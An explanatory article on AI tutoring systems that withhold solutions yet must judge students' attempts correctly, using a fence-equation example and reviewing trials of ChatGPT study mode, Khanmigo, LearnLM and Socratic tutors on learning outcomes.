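# AI tutors that withhold solutions and still judge student work correctly

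## What does it mean to withhold a solution and still judge the work?

An AI tutor is a program that helps a student learn by exchanging messages with them, usually about a problem the student is working on. Most new ones run on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can solve almost any school exercise, but a student who copies the solution may learn little. Developers and teachers therefore often instruct the tutor to withhold the solution and help with questions and hints instead.

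A student who has tried a problem also wants to know whether the attempt is right. An *attempt* is whatever the student submits for judgement (a final answer, one step or a whole worked solution), and a *verdict* is the tutor's statement about whether all or part of the attempt is correct. Giving a verdict conflicts with withholding the solution, because almost any true remark about a wrong answer also narrows down the right one. Most of the direct evidence on this conflict comes from mathematics, logic and programming, and much of it relies on simulated students or on models that newer ones have replaced.

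### A fence, a gate and five attempts

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) includes an exercise that shows the difficulty. In the study, 400 American adults practised writing equations for fences. In the first practice problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides x and y. One of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate opening that needs no fence. The task is to write an equation for the yard. A full rectangle would take 2x + 2y feet of fencing, and the gate opening reduces that by 10, so the *reference solution*, the correct answer that the system holds, is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Here are five things a student might hand in.

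| Attempt | Correct? | What the student did |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 | Yes | Took the gate off the full perimeter |
| 2x + 2y = 510 | Yes | The same, then added 10 to both sides |
| x + 2y = 500 | No | Dropped a whole side instead of 10 feet of it |
| 2x + 2y + 10 = 500 | No | Added the gate instead of subtracting it |
| 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, "because the gate uses up 10 of the 500 feet" | The equation is, the reasoning isn't | Made two mistakes that cancel |

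The equation 2x + 2y = 510 is a *valid alternative*, a correct attempt that differs from the reference solution in form or method. The same yard dimensions, such as 100 by 155 feet, satisfy both this equation and the reference equation. A tutor that only compared symbols would reject it. Asher and colleagues avoided this by having a program test equivalence numerically and accept any algebraically equivalent form.

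The two wrong equations differ in how much the tutor can hint without giving away the answer. If the student writes x + 2y = 500, the tutor can ask about the side with the gate, and the student still has work to do. But 2x + 2y + 10 = 500 has only one wrong sign, so "check your sign" reveals the correct equation.

In the last row, the student thinks the gate uses up 10 of the 500 feet. That reasoning would leave 490 feet for the rest and lead to 2x + 2y = 490, which is the same sign error in another form. But the student mistakenly puts the minus 10 on the left-hand side and gets the right equation. A tutor that sees only the equation can't tell that the reasoning was wrong.

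### What a reply can get right or wrong

Suppose the student submits x + 2y = 500. The tutor might reply that the equation is wrong and ask how much of the gated side still needs a fence. That verdict is right and the answer stays hidden, as intended. If the tutor instead replies that the equation should read 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, the verdict is still right, but the reply causes *answer leakage*, which means revealing the final answer, or a decisive step, that the student was supposed to find. A reply of "Correct, well done" doesn't reveal the answer, but the verdict is wrong. The tutor is most likely to fail in both ways when the student submits a correct equation in a different form, such as 2x + 2y = 510. If it misses the equivalence and replies "Not quite, it's 2x + 2y − 10 = 500", it rejects correct work and gives away the answer.

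In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models on single steps of logic proofs and counted two kinds of wrong verdict separately. *Over-validation* is the share of wrong attempts that the tutor accepts as valid, and *over-rejection* is the share of valid alternatives that it marks as wrong. Accepting wrong attempts reinforces misconceptions, while rejecting valid alternatives discourages students from reasoning their own way. A single accuracy figure would not show which of these errors a tutor is prone to.

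In a fifth case, the reply contains no verdict. The sample chat that Asher and colleagues print begins with an example. A participant submitted x + 2y = 500. The tutor replied, "You're off to a great start by using the variables x and y!" and asked for the perimeter of an ordinary rectangle with no gate. The participant offered 2x + 2y = 500 and got a "Spot on!", which was correct for the simpler question but would have been wrong for the original one. The participant then reasoned that the gated side needs no fence and went back to x + 2y = 500. Again, the tutor did not call the equation wrong. It praised the idea of subtracting the gate and asked whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant got the right answer on the fourth try.

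The tutor's instructions explain this. They labeled the student's answer "INCORRECT or INCOMPLETE", called for encouragement and guiding questions, and prohibited giving the correct answer yet. They included no direction to tell the student the verdict.

A reply like that doesn't reveal the solution or say anything false, so a check for only those two faults would pass it. It did no obvious harm in the fence chat. In *Khanmigo Doesn't Love Kids*, the education writer Meyer gives a worse example from Khanmigo, the tutor made by the nonprofit Khan Academy. On an exercise about finding the equation of a line, he suggests typing in gibberish such as "y = 2345x + 0000" and asking for help. In the response he reports, Khanmigo restated the goal and asked whether the student knew the slope, but didn't mention the equation already on the screen. The request was for help rather than a verdict, but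 a human tutor would almost certainly have commented on that equation.

### Language models and the older tutoring systems

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text, one small piece at a time. Further training, much of it on conversations, makes it follow instructions and answer questions. Developers steer it with a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions placed before the student's first message and normally hidden from the student. OpenAI explained in *Introducing study mode* (2025) that ChatGPT's tutoring feature ran on "custom system instructions" of this kind, and conceded that the approach would lead to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. The instructions are not very secret. In *OpenAI*, a blog post on the launch, the programmer Willison (2025) tried a few ways of getting ChatGPT to print them and received the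 same text each time, which he took to be the real prompt.

In the fence tutor, for example, the model was given the answer it had to withhold. For each reply, Asher and colleagues sent the model (Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash) a single string of text containing the instructions, the conversation so far and a closing line. The instructions included the problem, the correct equation and an explanation of it, followed a few lines later by an order not to reveal the equation. Only the model's compliance with that order kept the equation from the student.

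Asher and colleagues used ordinary code, rather than the model, to judge the student's work. The code scored each equation and chose the tutor's instructions: one set for a wrong equation, another for a correct one, and a third, used after six replies without success, for stating and explaining the answer. This works well for 2x + 2y = 510, but it would not help the student whose two mistakes cancel, because the code would find a correct equation and instruct the model to congratulate them.

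Designers of *intelligent tutoring systems*, the older kind of teaching software, gave the program much more information. Experts write the problems in advance and map out the solution steps for each, and the program judges a student's step by looking for it on the map. For 32 logic proof problems from a tutor used in an American university's discrete mathematics course, Yasir and colleagues built such a map as a graph of every state that a proof could reach under 15 rules of inference. A step is valid if the graph contains it. They call a valid step optimal if it also shortens the distance to the conclusion, and a valid alternative if it doesn't. The graph also records which rule and which earlier statements justify each step, which is the check that the fifth fence attempt needs. A student who derives a true statement but cites the wrong rule for it gets an "incorrect".

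These systems take labour to build because someone has to create the solution paths for each new problem and, as Asher and colleagues point out, foresee every likely mistake and write a hint for it. Yasir and colleagues add that the systems offer little conversation to a student whose work departs from the expected path. Language models need none of this preparation and can discuss any attempt, however the student words it, which explains much of their appeal to developers.

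Older systems also used a *hint ladder*, a sequence of hints from vague to explicit. For the fence problem, it might begin with "Look again at the side with the gate", go on to "How many feet of that side need fencing?", then "That side needs x − 10 feet", and finish with the equation itself. The last hint, which states the step or the answer, is the *bottom-out hint*. Newer tutors have kept the idea, so in practice tutors often withhold a solution only temporarily. According to Renshaw's *(US) What happens if a student gets an answer wrong?*, Third Space Learning's AI tutor, Skye, gives a hint and asks for another try, and after three wrong answers talks the student through the correct one. The fence tutor's limit of six replies is a crude hint ladder.

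The other part is a record of which problems each student got right and which skills they seem to have mastered. A language model has no such record unless somebody supplies it. In product tests between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy found that its tutor, Khanmigo, had access to the problem on the screen but not to the student's earlier results. Adding a summary of recent right and wrong answers raised correctness on the next problem by 3.4%.

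### How much help is too much

Educators call graduated help *scaffolding*. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in this sense in 1976, in a paper on how a tutor helped young children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. Scaffolding makes the next step manageable and leaves the learner to take it. In the fence problem, asking for the perimeter of a yard with no gate is scaffolding because it reduces the task to a piece the student can manage, but writing 2x + 2y for them is not. Leading the student to the answer entirely through questions is usually called *Socratic tutoring*.

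Deciding how much scaffolding to give is hard. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the choice between giving help and withholding it the *assistance dilemma*. Help saves time and prevents pointless floundering, but it can also leave the student with too little thinking to do. If the tutor withholds help, a weak student may not know enough to make progress. Asher and colleagues warn that a badly pitched Socratic tutor may end up "replacing one unanswerable question with a series of them". No fixed setting will suit everyone, because the right amount of help depends on the student and the problem, and the tutor has to infer from a few typed words what the student understands.

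Telling a student whether their work is correct is itself a form of help. A student who learns that x + 2y = 500 is wrong learns something about the yard, so a tutor might reasonably wait a turn before saying so, to give the student a chance to find the error alone. Withholding the verdict becomes a mistake when the student remains unaware of the error or takes the tutor's friendly tone to mean that the equation is right.

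Yasir and colleagues go further and treat over-rejection and over-validation as the two sides of the assistance dilemma, which stretches the idea. The dilemma is about how much help to give, and either more or less could be right for a given student at a given moment. But no student should be told that a correct equation, such as 2x + 2y = 510, is wrong. Withholding the solution is a teaching decision that a designer can defend or revise, whereas a false verdict is an error under any teaching policy.

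### What the study modes promise

By late 2026 the main AI assistants all have a tutoring mode, and the companies describe these modes similarly. The companies are explicit that the tutor withholds solutions but much vaguer about judging student work.

OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, says the mode can guide a student with questions instead of giving the answer right away, give feedback on answers, and help correct misunderstandings. The page also warns that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer, and most users can switch it off at any time. Some schools can make it compulsory, and parents can schedule hours during which a teenager's new chats start in it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, since August 2026 users the company identifies as under 18 have automatically been placed in a version of ChatGPT that has learning as one of its main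 aims.

Google's equivalent, Guided Learning, asks probing and open-ended questions and breaks problems down step by step. Heymans (2025) reports in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that Google found better prompting alone was not enough to make a useful learning tool, so it trained models specially for teaching. OpenAI had started with instructions and planned to train the behaviour in later. On judging student work, Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps* describes practice questions "with feedback and hints" but does not specify what the feedback includes.

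Claude has a learning mode that "guides discovery rather than answering directly", according to Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together*. It began as a feature for universities and was later released to everyone, as Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reports. Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) contains one public set of the underlying instructions, written for a calculus course. Claude is to use leading questions, avoid solving homework problems directly, and give "gentle nudges" when students head in the wrong direction. None of the instructions requires it to state whether an answer is right, so a model could follow them all and never tell the student with x + 2y = 500 that the equation is wrong.

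Khan Academy makes the firmest promise to withhold solutions. *Khanmigo is your always-available teaching assistant* advertises a tutor that has students solve problems "without giving you direct answers", and the two-year school trial reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) used Khanmigo set up to coach in this way. A separate "math agent" checks calculations and expressions before the tutor replies. Khan Academy's product tests counted both mathematical errors and answers given away before the student had submitted anything, so they covered both judging and withholding, though mathematical errors include more than wrong verdicts on student work. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, the founder, Khan, says the tutor now prompts students to explain how they arrived at an answer. Only a question like that would reveal the mistake of the student who wrote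 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 because the gate "uses up" ten feet of fence.

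## Do students learn more when a tutor holds back the answer?

The makers of study modes assume that students learn more from working out an answer than from reading one. The evidence partly supports this. In the central trial, students who could get answers from a chatbot during practice later did worse without it, while those given hints instead did not. It is less clear that a tutor that withholds answers teaches more than ordinary practice does. The best evidence of a gain comes from an experiment whose tutor gave the answer after six unsuccessful replies.

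Most of the studies here are randomised trials, which assign students to groups by chance so that the groups differ only in teaching and luck. Researchers usually give results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.1 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

### Tutoring research before language models

In 2001, Carolyn Rosé, Johanna Moore and colleagues had human tutors teach basic electricity either by Socratic questioning or mainly by explaining. The students with Socratic tutors tended to learn more, but the sample was small.

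In the same year, Michelene Chi and colleagues published a study of tutors who taught eighth-graders about the circulatory system from a written text. They told some tutors to give no explanations or feedback, only prompts that kept the student thinking and talking. These students learned as much as those whose tutors could explain freely, so the explanations seem to have added little. But the tutors who gave only prompts also didn't say whether answers were right, and their students had a correct text in front of them. A student who writes x + 2y = 500 for the fence problem usually has no such text to check it against.

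Later work suggested that the benefit of dialogue depends on how hard the material is for the student. In 2007, Kurt VanLehn and colleagues reported seven experiments on learning physics, which tested whether students learned more from dialogue with a human or computer tutor than from reading a text with the same content. Dialogue was clearly better when beginners studied material written for more advanced students, but it had no reliable advantage over reading when the material suited the student's level.

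VanLehn's 2011 review of human and computer tutoring, still the standard reference, found that human tutors raised scores by 0.79 SD over teaching without a tutor, compared with the 2 SD many people believed at the time. Computer tutors that judged each step of a solution raised scores by 0.76 SD, and programs that judged only the final answer raised them by 0.31. Systems that questioned students about the reasoning behind each step, the closest in the review to today's Socratic chatbots, raised scores by 0.40 SD.

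These averages come from different experiments in different subjects, so they give only a rough ranking of the methods. They suggest that judging each step is valuable and that more questioning within a step may not add much. The step-judging tutors also tended to tell students promptly whether a step was right, and to offer a series of hints that ended with the step itself. Their results therefore support a tutor that withholds the answer for a while and says openly what is right and wrong.

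### What an answer-giving chatbot does to learning

Few studies of language-model tutors measure whether students learned. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, sorted 88 studies by the strongest claim that each could support. Sixty-two had an explicit policy for how the tutor should help. Only ten of the 88 measured learning in real people, and only one met the strict standard for transfer to new material or retention after a delay. Many of the others never set out to measure learning. Adak and colleagues answer their title's question with a "conditional yes", because whether the tutors teach depends on how they help, how much students engage and when learning is tested.

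The central experiment on withholding answers is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics in three groups. One had a textbook and notes, another also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot that would give answers, and the third had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints instead. Ler's *Balancing the Equation* reports that practice scores rose by 48% with the plain chatbot and by 127% with the hint-giving tutor. It also reports that when the students then worked without AI, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% worse than classmates who had never had it.

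The hint-giving tutor prevented that loss, but as Asher and colleagues point out, its users learned no more than the students who had practised with a textbook and notes. So a tutor can more than double practice scores without raising exam scores. This is a good reason to distrust any claim for a tutor that is based on how well students do while using it.

The trial also can't show how much of the difference came from withholding. The hint-giving tutor's prompt contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes, which the plain chatbot lacked. Some of its advantage may have come from this information. Ler describes the trial as a comparison between a bundle of safeguards and none, and adds that nobody has yet run a trial that tests withholding alone.

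### Khanmigo in eighteen schools

The largest school trial, *One Click Away*, tested a tutor that withholds answers in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. It randomly assigned grades either to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions or to continue with their usual remedial teaching. The analysis covers 6,902 results, each from one student in one term.

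The grades that used Khanmigo gained about 1.3 more national percentile ranks per term than the other grades, or 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Most of the gain came in the second year, when students practised more. Some students left the remedial programme as they improved but stayed in the analysis, which lowers the average gain. For students who took part throughout the second year, the estimated effect was 0.14 SD.

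The AI may have contributed little to these gains. Studies of Khan Academy without a chatbot find similar gains for similar amounts of practice, and *One Click Away* concludes that "nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it." Many of the comparison classes also used other practice software, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the AI or of withholding answers.

Students also made little use of the tutor. Almost all (96%) messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, but the message records show no detectable change in how often students used it. Withholding answers can only help students who ask the tutor something, so the trial is better evidence about how tutors reach students than about whether they should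 give answers.

### Tutors with a human supervisor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, under more favourable conditions. In the trial, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools answered multiple-choice mathematics questions on the Eedi platform. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received help without having to ask for it. Some got a pre-written hint about their mistake. Others chatted with a human tutor or with LearnLM, which was instructed to guide students towards finding their own mistake. After the hint or chat, students tried the same question again.

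| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on at least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because the student answers that question without help. LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on it, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Its advantage over the written hint is much more certain.

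Human tutors read every message LearnLM drafted before it reached a student. They sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unedited and changed only a character or two, usually an emoji, in about 2% more. A later check of the edited messages found five factual errors, which is a very low rate, but the students never saw those errors. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, an otherwise admiring review, makes this point and estimates that a student who used such a tutor in every mathematics lesson might see about 12 errors a year.

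LearnLM also didn't have to work out whether the student was wrong, because the platform had already marked the answer. The prompt included the student's wrong choice and an explanation of the misconception behind it. The result is good evidence that conversation can correct a known mistake. It is weaker evidence about withholding the answer, since the students who got a written hint also had to find the answer themselves.

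### The Carnegie Mellon proof course

A study in a Carnegie Mellon course comes closer to comparing a tutor that gives answers with one that doesn't, though commentators have concluded more from it than the data support. Chen, Judicke and colleagues built two tools for students in an introductory discrete mathematics course (*Generative AI alone may not be enough*, 2025). One was a GPT-4o chatbot, and the other reviewed written proofs. The second tool had the correct answers in its prompt, commented on the student's proof as a whole and highlighted the passages that were wrong. The developers did not let students converse with it, to stop them from extracting the solution.

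The proof reviewer assesses a student's attempt in detail without revealing the solution. Ler writes that students who used it more scored better on exams, while those who relied on the answer-giving chatbot scored worse, but the paper's findings are less clear-cut.

The chatbot was also instructed to ask Socratic questions and withhold answers and proof steps, and it revealed them only when a student kept insisting. The comparison is therefore between firm and weak withholding, and the two tools also differed in what students could do with them.

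The experiment randomised only when students got access to the two tools, which they received together. Of the 148 students who stayed in the experiment up to the second midterm exam, about half got access after the first midterm and the rest after the second. While only the first group had access, it averaged 99.6% on homework, compared with 96.6% for the others. The groups' exam scores did not differ significantly. These randomised comparisons measure the effect of the two tools combined.

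The comparison between the tools is correlational because students chose how much to use each. Students who used the chatbot more scored lower on the third midterm, even after Chen and colleagues controlled for earlier exam results, homework and the students' confidence in their ability. Use of the proof reviewer was not associated with scores on that exam. By the final exam, chatbot use was no longer associated with scores. Less confident students now used the proof reviewer more, and heavier use of it was associated with higher final scores.

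Struggling students may have turned to the chatbot more often, and Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether chatbot use is a cause or a consequence of low confidence. One student they interviewed thought the chatbot was doing some harm, and said that with it available "I actually tend to forget a lot of things." The worry is reasonable, but the course doesn't establish that firmly refusing to give answers improves exam results.

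### The fence experiment

The experiment by Asher and colleagues, published in November 2026, gives the most direct evidence for a Socratic tutor. All 400 participants had failed a screening question about a fence beside a river. Each tried three practice problems, beginning with the dog daycare and its gate, and got one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt:

- The correct-answer group saw whether their equation was right, along with the correct equation.
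- The generic-explanation group also saw a pre-written explanation and a labelled diagram.
- The personalised-explanation group saw all of this and, after a mistake, two or three sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about their particular error.
- The Socratic group chatted with the fence tutor, which ran on the same model.

In a plan registered before the study, Asher and colleagues predicted that the Socratic tutor would take much longer, feel more burdensome and teach no more than the explanations did.

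The Socratic group spent an average of 13.3 minutes on the practice session, while the other groups took about seven. Participants in the Socratic group made 206 errors on their first attempts, and the tutor coached them to a correct equation after 131 of these (64%). On a test straight afterwards, they scored 54% on harder versions of the practised problems, compared with 48% for the group given generic explanations and 42% for the group given personalised ones. Adjusted for earlier knowledge, the Socratic group's advantage over the two explanation groups combined was 9 percentage points, or 0.24 standard deviations.

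A repeat of the experiment could easily find a smaller advantage or none. The p-value was .048, just under the conventional cutoff of .05, which means that a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in twenty if the method had no effect. The Socratic group also did no better than the others on two other test problems, one like the screening question and one that combined several skills. In the study's favour, the result went against the researchers' own prediction, so wishful analysis is an unlikely explanation.

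Participants in the Socratic sessions found them less frustrating (by 0.39 SD), less demanding of effort and emotion (0.38 SD) and more interesting (0.38 SD) than the explanation groups found their sessions, even though the Socratic sessions took nearly twice as long. The reduction in perceived demands was greater for participants who scored lower on the screening question, although Asher and colleagues had worried that the questions would frustrate people who knew little to begin with.

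Within the Socratic group, people who resolved more of their errors also did better on the test and enjoyed the session more. Asher and colleagues think such tutoring works because it lets people turn a failure into a success. This part of the evidence is correlational, though. Stronger participants probably resolved more errors and would have scored higher anyway.

The experiment doesn't support a tutor that never gives the answer, because the six-reply limit meant that a participant who got nowhere soon learned it. Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in Ghana use through WhatsApp, also gives hints first, then a worked solution to those who are still stuck. Ler reports that in a randomised trial with about 1,000 students in eleven schools, Rori's users gained 0.36 SD over their peers. That trial compared having Rori with not having it, so it can't show whether the order mattered. But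 both tutors with a clear advantage over ordinary practice or explanation would eventually give the answer.

### Withholding the answer or requiring an attempt

Most tutors ask students to attempt a problem before they get help and also withhold the answer afterwards. These are separate policies, and the trials differ on both.

| Study | Did help follow an attempt? | Could students get the answer? | Later results without help |
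|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Not necessarily | Yes from the plain chatbot; the other had orders to give hints | Plain chatbot 17% below the textbook group; hint-giving tutor level with it |
| *One Click Away* | Not necessarily | Khanmigo had orders to refuse | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year above usual remedial teaching |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Yes | LearnLM had orders to guide students to their mistake | 5.5 points above human tutors, with a range that includes zero |
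| Chen and colleagues | Yes for the proof reviewer, not for the chatbot | Only from the chatbot, by insisting | No difference in exams |
| Asher and colleagues | Yes | After six replies | 0.24 SD above explanations on practised skills, no difference on others |

The harm in the Bastani trial came from a chatbot that students could consult before trying a problem themselves. A student who pastes in the problem and copies the answer skips both the attempt and the search for the error. Requiring an attempt would prevent some of this, even if the tutor gave the answer immediately afterwards.

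The fence experiment shows how well that simpler policy can work. All four groups had to attempt each problem first, and three of them saw the correct equation straight away. On the problem that resembled the screening question, the average score rose from 15% to 64%, with no reliable difference between the groups. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because the experiment admitted only people who had just got such a problem wrong, and some of them would have done better on a second try. Still, attempting a problem and then seeing the answer seems to be a reasonably good way to learn. Adding explanations to the answer did not reliably improve scores, although participants rated answers with explanations as more helpful.

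The Socratic group then did better than the explanation groups on the practised skills, but withholding the answer was only one of several differences. Participants in the Socratic group also got to try again, worked on smaller questions, received comments on each reply, were encouraged, and spent more time on the material. Asher and colleagues say that their design can't separate the effects of these features, and that the other groups might have gained as much from spending the same extra time on practice problems. The researchers expect the Socratic tutor to remain better for learners with many gaps in their knowledge, but they haven't tested that.

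*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in the same school district as the Khanmigo trial. It tested mastery practice, in which students aim for three correct answers in a row, with and without an AI tutor. Mastery practice made students more likely to reach that target but did not by itself improve their learning on a later test. Combining it with the tutor produced the most encouraging results on that test, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised.

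A clean test of withholding would vary only whether the tutor stated the answer after a student's first wrong attempt or held it back. Every student would get the same problems, the same right-or-wrong feedback, the same chances to retry and the same amount of time. Until somebody runs that trial, the case for withholding itself rests on tests that combine it with other methods.

### When students need to be told

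The oldest argument against withholding answers is that beginners learn better by studying solutions than by searching for them. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students who studied worked examples in algebra (problems with full solutions) later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had practiced by solving problems. Sweller argues that searching for a solution uses up the limited mental capacity a beginner needs to learn the method. In 2016, Bruce McLaren and colleagues reported that chemistry students learned as much from worked examples as from problems with tutoring, in much less time.

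This advantage shrinks as students become more competent, and an example that helped a beginner can hinder someone who already knows the method. Asher and colleagues similarly expect Socratic tutoring to have little benefit on problems that students can solve alone, or for students too far behind to answer even the smaller questions. Students that far behind may need teaching before a tutor's questions can help them. The fence experiment doesn't settle the argument about worked examples, because students received its explanations after attempting the same problem rather than before starting a new one.

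A more practical objection is that holding back the answer can frustrate students. In the LearnLM trial, human supervisors edited the model's drafts most often because they expected its questioning to frustrate the student. These changes to the pace made up 44.3% of all edits, and all five supervisors interviewed raised the problem. One said that students often became frustrated and lost all interest in the question. Another said the model would keep asking questions after a student had got the answer right, and the student would reply, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" In that case the tutor had nothing left to withhold, and it would have served the student better to confirm the answer and let them move on.

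These complaints seem to conflict with the fence experiment, where the Socratic group was less frustrated, but the settings were very different. Asher's participants were adults earning money for a session of about 20 minutes, and their tutor stopped asking questions once it had confirmed a correct equation. The LearnLM students were teenagers in a mathematics lesson, with a supervisor who could step in to help. The results from adults may not hold for a tired 14-year-old who wants to finish.

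Students who lose patience can also stop cooperating. In the Khanmigo trial, only 14.5% of student messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39.4% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, which might show minimal effort or might be what a Socratic tutor asks for. A further 12.6% were low-effort messages such as "idk" or requests for the answer. One student, in the paper's paraphrase, wrote "just give me it I already got it wrong". Khan told Chalkbeat that the study highlighted "how much motivation matters". As Ler notes, a student can also switch to one of the many homework apps that give the answer.

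The most developed argument against a fixed rule comes from TutorMoments, a set of tests based on real tutoring sessions. *When Help is Unhelpful*, the paper by Zhang, Ross and colleagues that introduces it, objects that existing tests reward a tutor for withholding answers or offering scaffolding whether or not the student needed it. Zhang, Ross and colleagues had 27 experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of American schoolchildren working online with human tutors. The teachers marked moments when the tutor made, or should have made, an important choice, and explained what the situation called for. In 738 moments, most of them thought the student needed scaffolding. In another 260, most thought the tutor should have asked more of the student, for instance by having the student justify an answer or work alone.

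Zhang and colleagues then replayed 520 of these moments, half of each kind, with seven language models as the tutor and another model as the student. When told little more than to tutor well, the models helped too much, making an appropriate demand in only 2% to 22% of the moments that called for one (4.6% for GPT-5.5). When the models were also told how the two kinds of moment differ, that range rose to between 40% and 83%, and appropriate scaffolding improved as well. The human tutors in the original sessions had made an appropriate demand in only 18% of the moments that called for one, but the teachers had deliberately picked many moments where the tutoring went wrong.

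The teachers' comments also show that a tutor can withhold the answer and still do the student's thinking. In one session, a student said they could manage a new problem without help, but the tutor still led them through every step with guiding questions. A teacher called this over-scaffolding because it took away the student's chance to make sense of the work and the tutor's chance to see what the student understood. That tutor might well have passed a check for answer leakage. In the fence problem, a series of small questions about each side and the gate could likewise leave the student with only numbers to fill in.

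TutorMoments measures agreement with teachers, and nobody has yet shown that students learn more from tutors that score well on it. A language model did the scoring, and it was much better at recognising scaffolding than at recognising a push for harder thinking. The teachers often disagreed about what a student needed. When several judged the same moment, they were unanimous 68% of the time about whether it called for scaffolding and 63% of the time about whether it called for a greater challenge.

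## What can a tutor honestly say about an attempt without giving away the solution?

Any true remark about a wrong attempt rules something out, so a tutor has to decide how much to rule out at once. In the fence problem, we can count what each remark rules out. Suppose a student knows that the lengths of fence add up to 500 feet but is unsure whether to count one or two sides of length x, whether to count one or two of length y, and whether to add 10 for the gate, subtract 10 or ignore it. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible equations. The student submits x + 2y = 500. The table lists five replies, from least to most specific, with the number of equations still possible after the student has heard that reply and all those above it.

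| Verdict | Sample reply | Equations left |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | "That equation isn't right yet." | 11 |
| How many errors | "Two things in it need to change." | 5 |
| Which part | "The 2y is fine. Both problems are with the sides of length x." | 2 |
| What kind of error | "You've dropped the whole gated side, but the gate takes up only part of it." | 1 |
| The correction | "It should be 2x + 2y − 10 = 500." | 1, with no work left |

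Real students don't have a list of twelve equations in mind, but counting the equations left after each reply shows when the tutor starts to give away the solution. Saying only "wrong" rules out just the equation the student has tried. By the fourth reply, only one equation fits, although the student still has to turn "only part of it" into algebra.

Whether that fourth reply counts as answer leakage depends on the definition. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for whether tutors treat students from different backgrounds equally, uses a strict one. The LLM judge, the language model that scores the tutors' replies, is instructed to count a hint as leakage if "only one next thought is possible" after it, and to assume a leak when in doubt. The fourth reply would probably count as leakage under these instructions, though many teachers would call it good tutoring.

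Telling a student how many mistakes they made can mislead them, even when the count is correct. The student in the table made one mistake, leaving out the gated side, but that made two parts of the equation wrong. If the tutor truthfully said "you've made one mistake", the student might change only one part and try again. Four equations on the list are one change away from x + 2y = 500, and all four are wrong.

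Research on older software suggests that the useful feedback lies between a bare verdict and a full solution. In 2015, Fabienne van der Kleij and colleagues pooled studies of computer feedback and found that telling students only whether they were right had almost no effect on learning (0.05 SD). Giving the correct answer had an effect of 0.32 SD, and fuller feedback, such as explanations, had an effect of 0.49 SD. Fuller feedback need not include the correction, however. In 2001, Albert Corbett and John Anderson compared three versions of a programming tutor. One made students fix each error at once, another only marked the error and left the repair to the student, and a third judged the work on request. All three groups did about equally well on later tests, though students who had to fix errors at once finished the exercises fastest.

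A tutor can also tell a student what is wrong with an argument without giving a score or a correction. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tried out at Imperial College London, that comments on students' written proofs. The model is instructed to give precise feedback without giving a grade or writing out a revised solution.

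Gohr and colleagues also want the system to be selective, since hearing about the most fundamental problem may help a student more than hearing about every slip. Selective feedback is honest as long as the student doesn't conclude that everything else is fine. A tutor can prevent that misunderstanding by saying, "The main problem is in line three, and I haven't commented on the rest."

### The arithmetic of guess-and-check

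A single verdict may reveal little, but students can ask for another. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a student who hasn't read the question can work out the answer from three "wrong" verdicts. A student who guesses at random without repeats needs 2.5 tries on average to choose the right option.

Whether questions with numerical answers are safer depends on how the tutor words its verdict. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100 and the tutor says only "wrong", a student guessing blindly needs 50.5 tries on average. If the tutor says "too high" or "too low", the student can start at 50, go to 25 or 75, and keep halving the range. One or two of these hints give only modest help, but six guesses can cover up to 63 numbers and seven can cover 127, so a student who keeps going finds the answer in at most seven tries, and in 5.8 on average.

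Students who already know part of the solution need even less information to find the rest. A student who has worked out everything in the fence problem except the sign in front of the 10 learns the whole answer when told "wrong" once, while a student who is lost learns almost nothing from it. How much a verdict reveals depends on which answers the student is still considering, so a tutor can't set it in advance.

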